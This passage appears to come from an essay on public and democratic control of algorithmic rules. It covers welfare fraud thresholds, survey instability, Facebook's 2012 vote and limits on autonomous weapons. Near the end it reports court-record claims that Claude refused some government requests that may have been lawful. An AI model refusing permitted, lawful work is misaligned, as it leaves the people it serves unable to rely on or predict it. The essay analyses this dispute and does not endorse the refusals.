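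A rule can work well, be accepted, or create a duty to obey it without doing the other two. An engineer working alone could find a setting that flags fewer honest claimants, even if nobody had agreed to it. Claimants might accept a biased system because the staff are friendly and the bias is hidden. A parliament can pass a clumsy and unpopular tax that people still ought to pay. An accuracy test therefore doesn't measure acceptance, and a poll with 80% approval doesn't show that the rule works or that the other 20% have a duty to obey it.

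In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) find that arguments for public control of AI usually appeal either to better results or to legitimacy, without explaining the legitimacy in detail. They place Rahwan's argument closer to the first kind. He would accept a calculation of what rational people would agree to, without anyone taking part. Wielinga and Buijsman think participation matters in itself, because developers who ignore the people their systems affect dominate them instead of treating them as equals.

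### Can the public judge a technical rule?

In the 1920s, the journalist Walter Lippmann argued that public opinion "does not reason, investigate, invent, persuade, bargain or settle". No one can be well informed about every policy question. Even experts have this limit, since a specialist in medicine may know little about monetary policy. Lippmann gave the public the smaller task of checking how the state uses force, after disagreeing experts and journalists had made the issues easier to understand.

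Rahwan replies that Lippmann missed the public's part in shaping values. Experts can influence values by supplying facts, such as the health benefits of exercise, and people then judge the experts by standards based on those values. At the welfare agency, a statistician would estimate how many more frauds a lower threshold would catch and how many more honest people it would put under investigation. The public would decide whether the gain is worth the harm.

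This division of labour is reasonable, but the two tasks are hard to keep apart. A resident who thinks an investigation means answering one letter will tolerate more investigations than one who knows it can hold up a family's rent for two months. Rahwan's answer also doesn't show that a survey or a vote would capture the public's values. He describes norms as the product of social and evolutionary forces, and a ten-minute questionnaire may record them badly.

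### Answers that depend on the question and the day

In the Moral Machine survey, people had to choose which of two groups a self-driving car should kill. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain simpler questions of this kind, and let about half of them also choose to treat both groups equally. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. An engineer could use the first figure to justify a car that favours women, although almost nobody chose that when equal treatment was an option.

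The Moral Machine's designers objected in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) that the first two options included the word "kill" and the option of equal treatment did not. Bigman and Gray had tried a version in which the car decides "who to save and who to kill" without considering personal features. With that wording, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, though 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender.

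Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors, who moved sliders to show how much each factor should count. For gender, fitness and social status, the most common choice was the midpoint, which meant equal treatment. On age, about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while the slider users clearly leaned towards saving the young. The sliders started at positions based on each visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced the result. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that people may not yet have consistent preferences on these questions.

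People also change their answers when the question stays the same. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people online which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up in every session, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled. In the larger of two experiments, with 52 usable participants, people almost never changed their answers on the easy pairs. On the three controversial pairs, 12% to 14% of their answers differed from the choice they usually made. Only five of the 52 gave the same answers to all six pairs every time.

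People do not seem to have been careless, because they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. They also wavered most over patients whom their own other answers rated about equally. Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each session, much as designers of voting-based systems do. Two models of the same person from different days agreed on only about 80% of possible cases. Some of the disagreement came from the modelling, since models of an imaginary person who followed a fixed rule agreed on about 89%.

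A vote's overall result can be stable even if individual answers are not, though Boerstler and colleagues did not measure this. Suppose 52% of residents usually favour a threshold of 0.9 and 48% usually favour 0.7, and each has a 13% chance of giving the opposite answer on a given day. If 10,000 residents vote, 0.9 almost always wins. In a mini-public of 100 with the same split, 0.9 loses about 28% of the time. These figures assume that people waver independently, which may not be true when, for example, heavy news coverage of a fraud scandal sways many of them at once.

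If a question is badly worded, asking more people only gives the agency a more precise measure of how residents respond to that wording. The agency would do better to ask in several ways and on more than one day, and to be wary of a rule that depends on which version of the question it used.

### Do people accept rules more readily when they have a say?

Wielinga and Buijsman review research on courts and other authorities that supports the claim about acceptance. People are more satisfied with a decision when they think the procedure was fair, even if they lose. They care about having a chance to be heard and about whether the decision-maker seems willing to consider their needs.

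Wielinga and Buijsman also describe a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. People thought the algorithm fairer when they could try out other divisions, discuss them and overrule it, but not when they were given an explanation of how it worked. Even with the power to overrule it, 80% of the groups kept its division. People may have valued having a say, or they may have discovered that they could not find a better division. If they valued having a say, the agency would gain acceptance by consulting claimants even when the threshold stayed the same. If seeing the alternatives persuaded them, the agency could publish the results of other thresholds.

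Public input may not make a decision legitimate in people's eyes if they object to the reasons behind it. In a 2022 study by Martin and Waldman, people did not regard an algorithm's decision as legitimate when it rested on arbitrary or morally objectionable grounds, even if the outcome was good. When the grounds were acceptable, people considered decisions with good outcomes more legitimate than those with bad outcomes.

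None of these studies quite tests the claim that matters for the agency. Lee and colleagues' participants discussed their own shares in a small group, whereas a claimant is one of about 100,000 and would probably never meet the people who spoke for her. Researchers could test the claim by telling some claimants that officials had set the threshold and others that a citizens' panel had, then comparing how they react to the same stopped payment. Even a large difference would be evidence only of acceptance, because claimants might feel better about a panel that was badly informed or had no real influence.

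### Consultation without power

If people accept decisions more readily after being heard, an organisation has a motive to hear them and then do what it had already planned. Critics call this participation-washing. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) cite Birhane and colleagues' warning that companies can use the results of participation for their own benefit while the communities that took part gain little. Maas and Moreno Inglés judge participation by Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder". On the lowest rungs, officials educate or manipulate citizens into supporting a decision. On the middle rungs, officials consult citizens but give their answers little weight. Citizens share or control the decision only on the top rungs. The AI laboratories' consultations on their models' rules have been on the middle rungs.

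Facebook's user vote of December 2012 formally gave users a share of power over its rules. The company had promised to hold a vote if a proposed rule change attracted enough comments, and to treat the result as binding if more than 30% of users took part. The Daily Dot reported that the changes Facebook announced that November drew more than 20,000 comments, which triggered a vote. One of those changes would abolish such votes, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*.

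Over seven days, 668,872 of Facebook's 1.01 billion users (about 0.07%) voted on whether to keep the site's old rules or adopt new ones. ABC News reported in *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012) that 589,141 voters (88%) wanted the old rules and 79,731 wanted the new ones. A binding result required about 300 million votes. In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Schrage (2012) announced on Facebook's behalf that the vote was therefore advisory and that the company would adopt the changes.

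Facebook had a reasonable argument for a minimum turnout, because otherwise a small organised group could write the rules for a billion people. The 88% were users who chose to vote, so their votes don't show what other users wanted. A random sample of 1,000 users, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, would have been better evidence of opinion than the 668,872 votes. But Facebook also decided what would happen if turnout was too low. It could have kept the old rules until enough users approved new ones, but under the system it chose, users who didn't vote in effect helped the company's proposal to pass.

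The comments may have achieved more than the vote. Schrage wrote that they had helped clarify the rules on privacy controls and on sharing information with affiliated companies. If so, public input improved the rules slightly, although most voters rejected them and the vote gave the rules no authority. ITPro reported in *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* that researchers had called an earlier Facebook vote, in 2009, "democracy theatre" meant to ward off criticism. Facebook said then that it would lower the 30% threshold, but it was still 30% in 2012.

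An agency can guard against this charge by publicly committing, before it asks for input, to a set of open options, a method for counting the answers and a plan in case few people respond. It could then explain any departure from the result.

### Does an algorithm need its own mandate?

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) doubts that algorithms need new forms of public participation and makes five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI. According to Maas and Moreno Inglés, one is that participation is expensive and slow, can lead to worse decisions, and so needs a strong justification. An institution might need democratic approval if it coerces people, affects their lives pervasively or draws them into a system of cooperation. Himmelreich argues that AI adds nothing new on any of these counts. He says it coerces people only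 where courts or governments already did, and that its pervasive effects come from the society around it. He also doubts that democracy is well suited to correcting injustice and oppression.

Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI, because medicine, finance and the courts depend on it. They see this lack of choice as a broader form of coercion. They add that nobody can separate a system's effects from society's, because designers build values into the system, for instance when they define fairness. They accept that involving everybody would be impractical and want representative groups to take part instead.

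Their point about design is stronger than the one about coercion. People cannot opt out of the electricity grid's standard voltage either, but few would say that it coerces them. A design choice such as the fairness measure can determine which group of people an agency mostly investigates, and the law that created the agency may not mention that choice.

The welfare agency already coerces people, and it acts under laws passed by an elected parliament, so on Himmelreich's argument existing institutions might be enough, provided they actually exercise control. In Amsterdam, the elected council heard of the fraud model very late. Himmelreich could answer that the city should have told its council earlier, which would cost less than creating a new assembly. His objection is therefore more persuasive against extra layers of participation than against public control itself, which he does not oppose.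 The dispute continues in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, where Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) list eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken.

### Who should decide?

Before the public can decide anything, someone has to decide who belongs to it. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan observed in 1983 that a vote cannot solve it, because someone would first have to decide who may vote in it.

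One answer is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say. At the welfare agency, this includes claimants and their children, landlords waiting for rent, caseworkers and taxpayers. Suppose there are a million taxpayers, and each of the 300 extra frauds that the agency catches with the lower threshold of 0.7 saves €5,000. The total saving is €1.5 million, or €1.50 per taxpayer. If everybody affected has one vote, people with €1.50 at stake outnumber the claimants by about ten to one. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have proposed giving people power in proportion to their stakes, but somebody must then measure those stakes, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how to do that.

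The main rival answer is that only those subject to a rule should decide it, meaning the people an authority can force to comply. The agency can demand bank statements from claimants and stop their payments, but it can do neither to a taxpayer who claims nothing. Claimants, including those who cheat, would then decide how closely the agency checks them, and the people who pay for the benefits would have no vote.

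That result seems wrong, but it follows only if the rule is the threshold alone. If the rule is the whole benefit system, taxpayers are subject to it too, because they must fund it and may one day claim from it. The public is then close to the ordinary electorate plus foreign residents, who pay taxes, claim benefits and undergo investigations but usually cannot vote for the parliament that sets the rules.

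Both answers therefore give claimants a say, and both count against letting a software supplier set the threshold. They differ about taxpayers only on narrow questions. A sensible arrangement might let the wider public decide how much to spend on benefits and give claimants more weight on how the agency investigates them. Maas and Moreno Inglés would vary the relevant group with the system's reach, from the few people affected by a medical tool to ChatGPT users worldwide. For weapons, the group may have to include people outside the state that makes the decision.

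### What a majority cannot justify

Suppose 1,000 residents, 100 of whom receive benefits, vote on the lower threshold. If 600 of the 900 other residents and 20 of the 100 claimants vote for it, 62% approve. A claimant who cannot pay her rent because of a mistaken investigation may ask why she should bear this harm. If the agency answers that 62% voted for the rule, it gives her no reason to accept it, and most of those who voted for it risked nothing themselves.

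Majority voting is easier to justify to the losers when everyone faces similar risks, or when the people who lose today can expect to win on other questions. Neither is true of these claimants, who will be in the minority next time too. The majority can fairly reply that every threshold harms somebody, and that letting the 100 decide would give each of them more power than anyone else. That is a reason not to let the minority decide, but it does not justify letting the majority impose whatever burdens it likes.

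Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object, for similar reasons, to the name "Democratic AI" for a system trained to find an economic arrangement that most people prefer. They argue that democracy involves more than majority voting and finding the most popular policy. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, gives the example of governing norms that restrain Christians from imposing churchgoing on everyone else.

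Rights protect a minority by removing some options before anyone votes. A law could forbid the agency to use nationality in its scores, or to cut off a family's entire income before hearing from them. A single claimant could enforce such a right in court without persuading a majority. However, thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 might both be compatible with everyone's rights, so rights are not enough to decide between them.

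A veto gives the minority power over that choice. If the agency needed separate majorities among claimants and other residents, the proposal above would fail, because only 20% of the claimants supported it. Maas and Moreno Inglés think that real control would include being able to refuse to have a system developed at all, an option participants in AI design often lack.

Giving claimants a veto also has drawbacks. It favours whatever the agency does now, which may be no fairer than the proposed rule. Claimants could also use it to block every check for fraud. A veto for claimants as a whole would not necessarily protect a smaller group among them, such as the self-employed. A more limited veto would send the rule back to the agency for revision. If claimants still objected, the elected parliament could adopt the rule only after answering their objections in public, and each claimant would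 keep the right to challenge it in court.

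## Proposals for society-level control of lethal force

Rahwan wants society to decide how much collateral damage is acceptable in autonomous warfare, but does not explain how. A legislature could vote for a numerical limit, but that would settle less than it seems to. Some writers want the public to control broader decisions, such as which missions machines may carry out or whether the country fights at all. Little of this public control exists yet. Defence ministries approve their own weapons, governments have not agreed on a treaty, and in 2026 an American AI company and the Pentagon fought in court over limits that no legislature had set.

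### A limit on civilian deaths

Suppose a legislature forbids autonomous weapons from carrying out any strike with more than one expected civilian death. To find the expected deaths, the army multiplies each possible number of deaths by its probability and adds up the results. A drone finds a rocket launcher beside a house where five civilians live. An attack would have a 10% chance of killing all five and a 90% chance of killing none, so the expected number of deaths is 0.5 and the law allows the strike. A law that instead limited the chance of killing any civilian to 5% would forbid it.

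The second rule is not simply stricter than the first, as some other invented strikes show.

| Strike | Chance of killing civilians | Deaths if that happens | Expected deaths | Cap of one expected death | 5% limit on any death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher beside a house | 10% | 5 | 0.5 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Car on a country road | 6% | 1 | 0.06 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Depot near a block of flats | 4% | 50 | 2 | Forbidden | Allowed |
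| Bunker near a crowded shelter | 1% | 90 | 0.9 | Allowed | Allowed |

The 5% limit does not depend on how many people would die, so it forbids the attack on the car and allows the one on the depot. Under the cap, a small chance of a massacre counts much the same as the near-certain death of one person. Both rules allow the strike near the shelter. A legislature that wanted to forbid that strike would need a further rule about the worst outcome, and would have to decide how unlikely an outcome must be before the army may ignore it.

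The cap also applies to each strike separately. Two hundred strikes like the one on the launcher would kill 100 civilians on average, and the cap would allow 2,000 such strikes. Armed forces want AI partly for its speed. Bloomberg reported that, under the US targeting doctrine of April 2026, AI is expected to "increase the tempo of operations". The legislature could set a total for each month or campaign, but it would still have to define a strike. An attack on a convoy with an expected toll of 1.6 civilian deaths would break the cap, but the same attack split into two, with an expected toll of 0.8 each, would not.

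The cap also does not depend on what a strike achieves. Proportionality could forbid the attack beside the house if the target were an empty truck, even though the expected toll is only 0.5. The cap would forbid a strike with an expected toll of 2, even on a launcher about to fire at a city. The legislature would have to decide whether to allow exceptions and who could grant them. For every strike below the cap, somebody would still have to judge whether the military advantage justified the risk.

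The rule also depends on accurate risk estimates. If the true chance of killing the family is 30% rather than the estimated 10%, the expected toll is 1.5 deaths, and the army breaks the rule with each strike while believing that it complies. Over 200 such strikes, it would kill about 300 people instead of 100. Investigators could discover the error afterwards, because about 60 strikes would have killed civilians instead of the predicted 20. Ten strikes would be too few to tell. Three or more deadly strikes out of ten would suggest a problem, but this would happen about 7% of the time even if the estimates were right. Investigators would also need access to the places the army had bombed.

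Finally, the legislature would have to decide whether to count the target as a possible civilian casualty. If it does, and a system is wrong about 10% of the men it marks, as Israeli officers said of Lavender, each targeted man adds 0.1 to the expected civilian toll. This makes little difference under the cap, but under the 5% limit the army could not attack any of these men, even one who was alone in an empty field, because the 10% chance that he is a civilian already exceeds the limit.

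The same officers said that the army had at one stage accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The army disputes this account. If the officers are right, it had already set such a number without a public vote.

### Goals as well as limits

A cap rules out some strikes, but it doesn't make the drone choose the less harmful of two permitted strikes. Society would have to help set the drone's goals to influence that choice.

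Suppose the drone can attack the launcher now or after it leaves the street. The army values an immediate attack at 8 points and a later one at 6, because the launcher might escape. The expected number of civilian deaths is 0.5 now and 0.1 later. If the legislature deducts 10 points for each expected death, attacking now scores 8 − 5 = 3 and waiting scores 6 − 1 = 5, so the drone waits. If it deducts only 2 points, attacking now scores 7 and waiting scores 5.8, so the drone attacks now. By setting the deduction, the legislature decides how much military advantage a civilian life is worth, which is the kind of trade-off Rahwan wants society to negotiate.

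But the army still decides what its targets are worth. If it triples both values, attacking now scores 24 − 5 = 19 and waiting scores 18 − 1 = 17, so the drone attacks at once, even though the legislature's deduction is still 10 points. To control the result, the legislature would also need to control how the army values targets, or have someone independent check the values.

Another difficulty is that citizens can debate a cap only if it is public, so the enemy would know it too. If a strike had a 10% chance of killing everyone in the nearest house, an enemy could protect a launcher from autonomous weapons by parking it beside a house with eleven residents. This would endanger the people the cap was meant to protect. A committee of legislators could set the numbers in secret, but then most citizens would have no more say than they do now.

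### Which missions to give to machines

All these rules assume that society has already accepted the weapon. Williams wants democracies to first debate whether to accept it. He thinks regulators focus too much on the start of a war and the attack on a target, a habit that comes from the just war tradition of ethical thought about when and how a state may fight. Williams expects control at either moment to come too late. Defences such as Patriot and Phalanx have to act faster than people can, and slowing them down would defeat their purpose.

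Williams would ask earlier which missions suit such systems and how far their autonomy should extend. His examples include a system that destroys incoming ballistic missiles within a defined volume of air, and one that helps soldiers suppress, and if possible capture alive, insurgents among the civilians of a city block. A public could accept the first mission and reject the second without agreeing on a number of acceptable deaths. Williams also asks whether democracies should accept some military disadvantage to keep their forces accountable, a question few defence ministries are likely to raise themselves.

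Williams doubts that a ban on a fixed category of weapon could work. A blinding laser can be defined by the way it harms people, but autonomy comes in degrees and depends on the circumstances. It also develops gradually. The engineering behind a ship's missile defence may one day contribute to a weapon that targets people in a city, and nobody can say in advance which piece of research goes too far. He therefore wants scientists, engineers, lawyers and soldiers to keep debating these questions, so that democratic values influence their work before a weapon is finished.

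Williams illustrates the force of professional values with a medal that the Pentagon planned for drone pilots and cyber operators. No law required the Pentagon to drop the plan, but it did so after critics complained that the award devalued courage and self-sacrifice. However, the armed forces went on using drones, so the episode shows only that professional values can affect how a military honours its members. Williams hopes that debate might produce a much stronger cultural prohibition, and cites research on the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He accepts that debate might instead produce limits that vary from case to case.

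Williams's proposal is weaker on how to end the debate. The values he lists include human dignity, accountability, citizen participation and national self-determination, which he acknowledges can conflict. He asks, for instance, whether a country could temporarily give up human control if that were the only way to avoid defeat by a genocidal dictatorship. Someone would have to decide this before the war began, but he proposes no procedure for deciding. A taboo would also do little to restrain a government whose people had never been free to debate the question.

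### The decision to fight

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies how people work with machines, would extend meaningful human control to the start of wars. Operators can fully control each attack even in a war that should never have started. Suchman took part in the UN talks on autonomous weapons and supports the demand for human control as a way to limit automation. But in a chapter of Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), she objects that the demand leaves in place the larger assumption that armies fight wars rationally and under control.

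Suchman therefore includes "all of us in whose names warfighting is conducted" among the humans who should have control. They would exercise it through democratic government and through international institutions that can hold governments to account. She suggests that meaningful control might include refusing to deploy a weapon if the war is illegal.

Her example is the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States wanted a UN resolution supporting the war, and its National Security Agency asked British intelligence to help spy on UN delegates for information it could use to win their votes. Katharine Gun, a translator at the British agency GCHQ, leaked the request, and the *Observer* published the story on 2 March. Gun hoped to stop Britain from joining the war. Despite her leak and huge protests around the world, the invasion went ahead, backed by false evidence that Iraq had weapons of mass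 destruction. The British government charged Gun under the Official Secrets Act but dropped the case in 2004, after her lawyer threatened to use the trial to examine whether the war was legal.

Suchman concludes that the public had far less power than the institutions that wanted war. The example is a bigger problem for her proposal than she acknowledges, because elected representatives approved the invasion of Iraq. The US Congress authorised force in October 2002, and the British House of Commons voted for it in March 2003. These votes were not an adequate check, because legislators relied on intelligence that their governments had selected. They needed independent access to the evidence, as a city council does when it reviews a fraud model. Such access is harder to provide for secret intelligence than for welfare records.

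Suchman wants control at one of the two moments that Williams considers overemphasised, but their concerns differ. Williams discusses the fear that machines will start a war. In one scenario he cites, armed autonomous systems wait just outside a hostile country's border while that country's systems shadow them from inside, and a mistake by either side starts the fighting. He doubts that such weapons would make the world much more warlike, because wars have many causes besides technology. Suchman is concerned with wars that governments choose, such as the one in 2003, which did not require autonomous weapons to start.

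Even a perfectly democratic decision about whether to fight would not settle how the drone should treat the house with five residents, though it might prevent the attack by preventing the war. If the country went to war for good reasons, its legislature would still have to decide which weapons to use and how much risk to civilians to allow.

### Freedom to challenge orders

A 2023 proposal for a "democratic offset" responds to the worry that authoritarian states will gain a military advantage from AI because they can collect data without restriction and have fewer scruples. It would have democracies rely on open disagreement and citizen participation as military strengths. The name adapts the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy of 2014 to 2018, which aimed to counter China and Russia with better technology.

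Human control of lethal force may be more valuable in some countries than in others. Under customary international law, a soldier who carries out an obviously unlawful order is responsible for it, and the military manuals of several countries tell soldiers to disobey such orders. But a person in the loop is a weak safeguard if refusal means prison or worse. Citizens of democracies risk less when they disobey, and they practice disagreeing with authority in peacetime.

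Under the proposal, software could warn an operator that an order seems illegal, or refuse to carry it out. Soldiers could reject the software's output, and civilians could question both. Developers would also have to offer at least one other way of representing the same data. For example, one model might classify a man with a rifle as a fighter, while another took account of the goats he was guarding. If the models disagreed, the operator would know the case was doubtful.

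The proposal's best example of useful disobedience is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 did not trust a satellite warning of an American missile attack. His decision supports letting people overrule machines, but he served a dictatorship, so it is poor evidence that disobedience depends on democracy. By the proposal's own account, much of the consultation about military software would have to happen in private for security reasons. The armed forces would then choose many of the people allowed to challenge them.

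### Weapons reviews

Legal review is the most widely accepted form of institutional control over new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

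The article does not specify who must carry out the review or how, and it does not require the state to publish the result. In practice a government judges its own weapon, much as Canadian departments assess their own algorithms, except that Canada publishes the assessments. The review is also narrower than the one Green would require of a welfare agency. It can stop an unlawful weapon, but it does not cover whether the public wants a lawful one.

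Autonomous weapons are also difficult to test. Suchman cites a distinction that the computer scientist David Parnas made in the 1980s, when the United States was planning a computerised defence against nuclear missiles. Testers can check that software meets its specification, but it is much harder to check that the specification suits the conditions of use, because this takes repeated trials in realistic conditions. Suchman thinks such trials are impossible for complex weapons with deadly consequences. A simulation could therefore show that the drone correctly multiplies probabilities by deaths, but not that its probabilities will be right in a city that nobody has simulated.

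Society-level control of an armed drone could continue after the drone is approved. Designers could record how the drone estimates civilian deaths, and reviewers could test those estimates before approving it. Planners could limit each mission to an area and a period for which the tests are informative. After the strikes, investigators could compare the predicted deaths with the actual ones, and the approval could lapse if the difference was too large. A legislature could require all of this, along with a public report. Even with these controls, investigators would discover some faults in the first version only after it had killed people.

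Reviews are also under pressure to move faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum on defences against drones that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. The memorandum calls for legal reviews of such weapons to take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Requiring reasons for a refusal is the opposite of Green's proposal, which would make the agency justify using an algorithm.

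There are good reasons for haste in this case. Soldiers without a defence against drones may die while waiting for approval, and a system that shoots at drones is less dangerous to civilians than one that hunts people. The memorandum also directs services to reuse safety reviews when nothing important has changed, which saves time without lowering the standard. The ten-day limit would be much more worrying for a weapon like the drone in the example, because reviewers would have to assess how it recognises people.

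### The Pentagon's directive

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, adds requirements for design, testing and senior approval to the legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior approval for urgent military need. The directive covers much of a weapon's life, but officials in the department that wants the weapon make the decisions.

A department can also change its own directive without a legislative vote. In June 2026 the president ordered an update to the directive. The deadline passed in September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version. Until it does, the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the policy.

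The targeting doctrine of April 2026 is even further from public control. According to Bloomberg, the Pentagon approved it without announcing it. Americans learned of it because journalists obtained it. The document is not classified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the only public edition dates from 2018. The new doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. Williams wanted democracies to debate such questions before their armed forces adopted the technology.

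### The United Nations talks

International rules would bind a government unwilling to restrain itself. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Before the convention's review conference that November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on such an agreement. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

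Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the conference reached a compromise under which a group of government experts has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, since the experts must now draft a document rather than only hold more discussions, but that document may not bind any state.

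The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The ban would rule out a drone that searches for enemy soldiers, even if a legislature had set a limit on civilian deaths. A drone that attacked only rocket launchers might remain legal, and governments could still cap the expected harm to people nearby.

The convention works by consensus, so any member state can block a decision. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, but they could not outvote the opponents in Geneva. A similar problem led supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines to negotiate their own treaty, which opened for signature in 1997. Most countries have joined it, but the United States, Russia and China have not. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would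 probably have the same weakness, though it might still make the weapons less acceptable.

International talks have one democratic advantage over a vote in a national legislature. The five people in the house beside the launcher cannot vote for the legislature that decides how much risk the drone may impose on them, but their own government can take part in the talks. That government may not represent them well, however, and under the consensus rule the country that sent the drone can veto the result.

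### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Williams noted that Britain's Ministry of Defence predicted in 2011 that disruptive military technology would come from commercial companies. This gives the companies some power over how armed forces use it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to use that power while negotiating a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. According to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, the company wanted to keep its restrictions on autonomous weapons and on surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon would not accept limits set by a private contractor. Hegseth wanted AI contractors to allow "all lawful uses".

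In February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March, and two courts have since reached different results under different laws:

- **California:** In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) quotes her finding that the designation was "illegal and baseless". The law in this case is mainly about adversaries who might sabotage military systems.
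- **Washington, D.C.:** In September, a federal appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case about a second designation. The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and authorised.

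The second law is broader, covering anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology's operation, with or without malice, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far. After the September ruling, the Pentagon could remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

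The cases were about what the government may do to a supplier, so neither ruling settles who should limit autonomous weapons. Both sides raised reasonable objections. Anthropic argued that current AI models are not reliable enough for such weapons, and a developer is well placed to know how its model fails. The Pentagon argued that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. Voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, who could drop the restriction as freely as they adopted it. The restriction also applies only to Anthropic's own product. In an earlier order in the California case, Lin noted that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", and it could then buy a model from a company with fewer restrictions.

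The dispute also shows why commanders might replace the kind of software the democratic offset calls for, which refuses illegal orders. PJ Media reports that, according to the court record, Claude had refused some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Some of those requests may have been lawful. Even commanders who have no wish to break the law have a practical reason to replace software if they cannot predict what it will refuse.

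Allowing "all lawful uses" gives the public control only to the extent that the law sets limits. American law does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. Congress could forbid certain missions or cap the risk to civilians, and those limits would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the software. The defence bill that a Senate committee approved in 2026 would write the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. That would make the requirement harder for a defence secretary to remove, but the Pentagon would still decide what is appropriate.

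## Whether society-level control can replace human judgement in an attack

Public control of autonomous weapons could replace the human operator only if it solved two problems. Most of the civilians at risk from a country's weapons cannot vote on its rules for using them, and a person or machine must still apply those rules in each attack, such as by judging whether a particular man is a fighter or a farmer.

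### People who never agreed

The consent objection to society-level control of weapons has two premises:

1. A social contract justifies a rule only to the people who are parties to the contract.
2. People under attack are not parties to the attacking country's contract.

The attacking country's approval of a rule therefore does not justify killing anyone under it. The five people who live beside the rocket launcher had no vote on the rule, whereas a welfare claimant who is outvoted on the fraud threshold usually had one.

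The objection means only that a vote cannot justify an attack that is otherwise unjustified. The attack could still be justified on other grounds, whether or not anybody had voted, for instance because the launcher is about to fire at a city. The objection doesn't favour a human operator either, since the family never agreed to depend on her judgement.

A follower of Rawls could reject the first premise and say that hypothetical agreement is enough. People behind the veil of ignorance would not know whether they would live in the country with the drone or in the house beside the launcher, so a rule they accepted would be fair to both. But then the reasoning justifies the rule, and a vote in one of the two countries adds nothing to that justification.

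### Treaties as contracts

A more promising reply is that the target's country can be a party too, because states make treaties about war with one another. Benbaji and Statman (2019) base their ethics of war on this idea in *War by Agreement*. They assume that people have a natural right to life but can trade away part of it by accepting social rules. One of their examples shows how a convention about lanes can change who may kill whom. A driver can save her own life only by swerving into another driver's path, which will kill the other driver. On an ordinary road, where she would have to enter the opposite lane, she must not do it. In the Sahara, where there are no lanes, she may, because neither driver has a better claim to the space.

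Rules have this power, according to Benbaji and Statman, if they meet three conditions:

- **Mutual benefit:** All parties can expect to gain from the rules, judging before anybody knows who will be unlucky.
- **Fairness:** The rules do not create or entrench unjust relations such as slavery.
- **Actuality:** Most members of the community really follow the rules.

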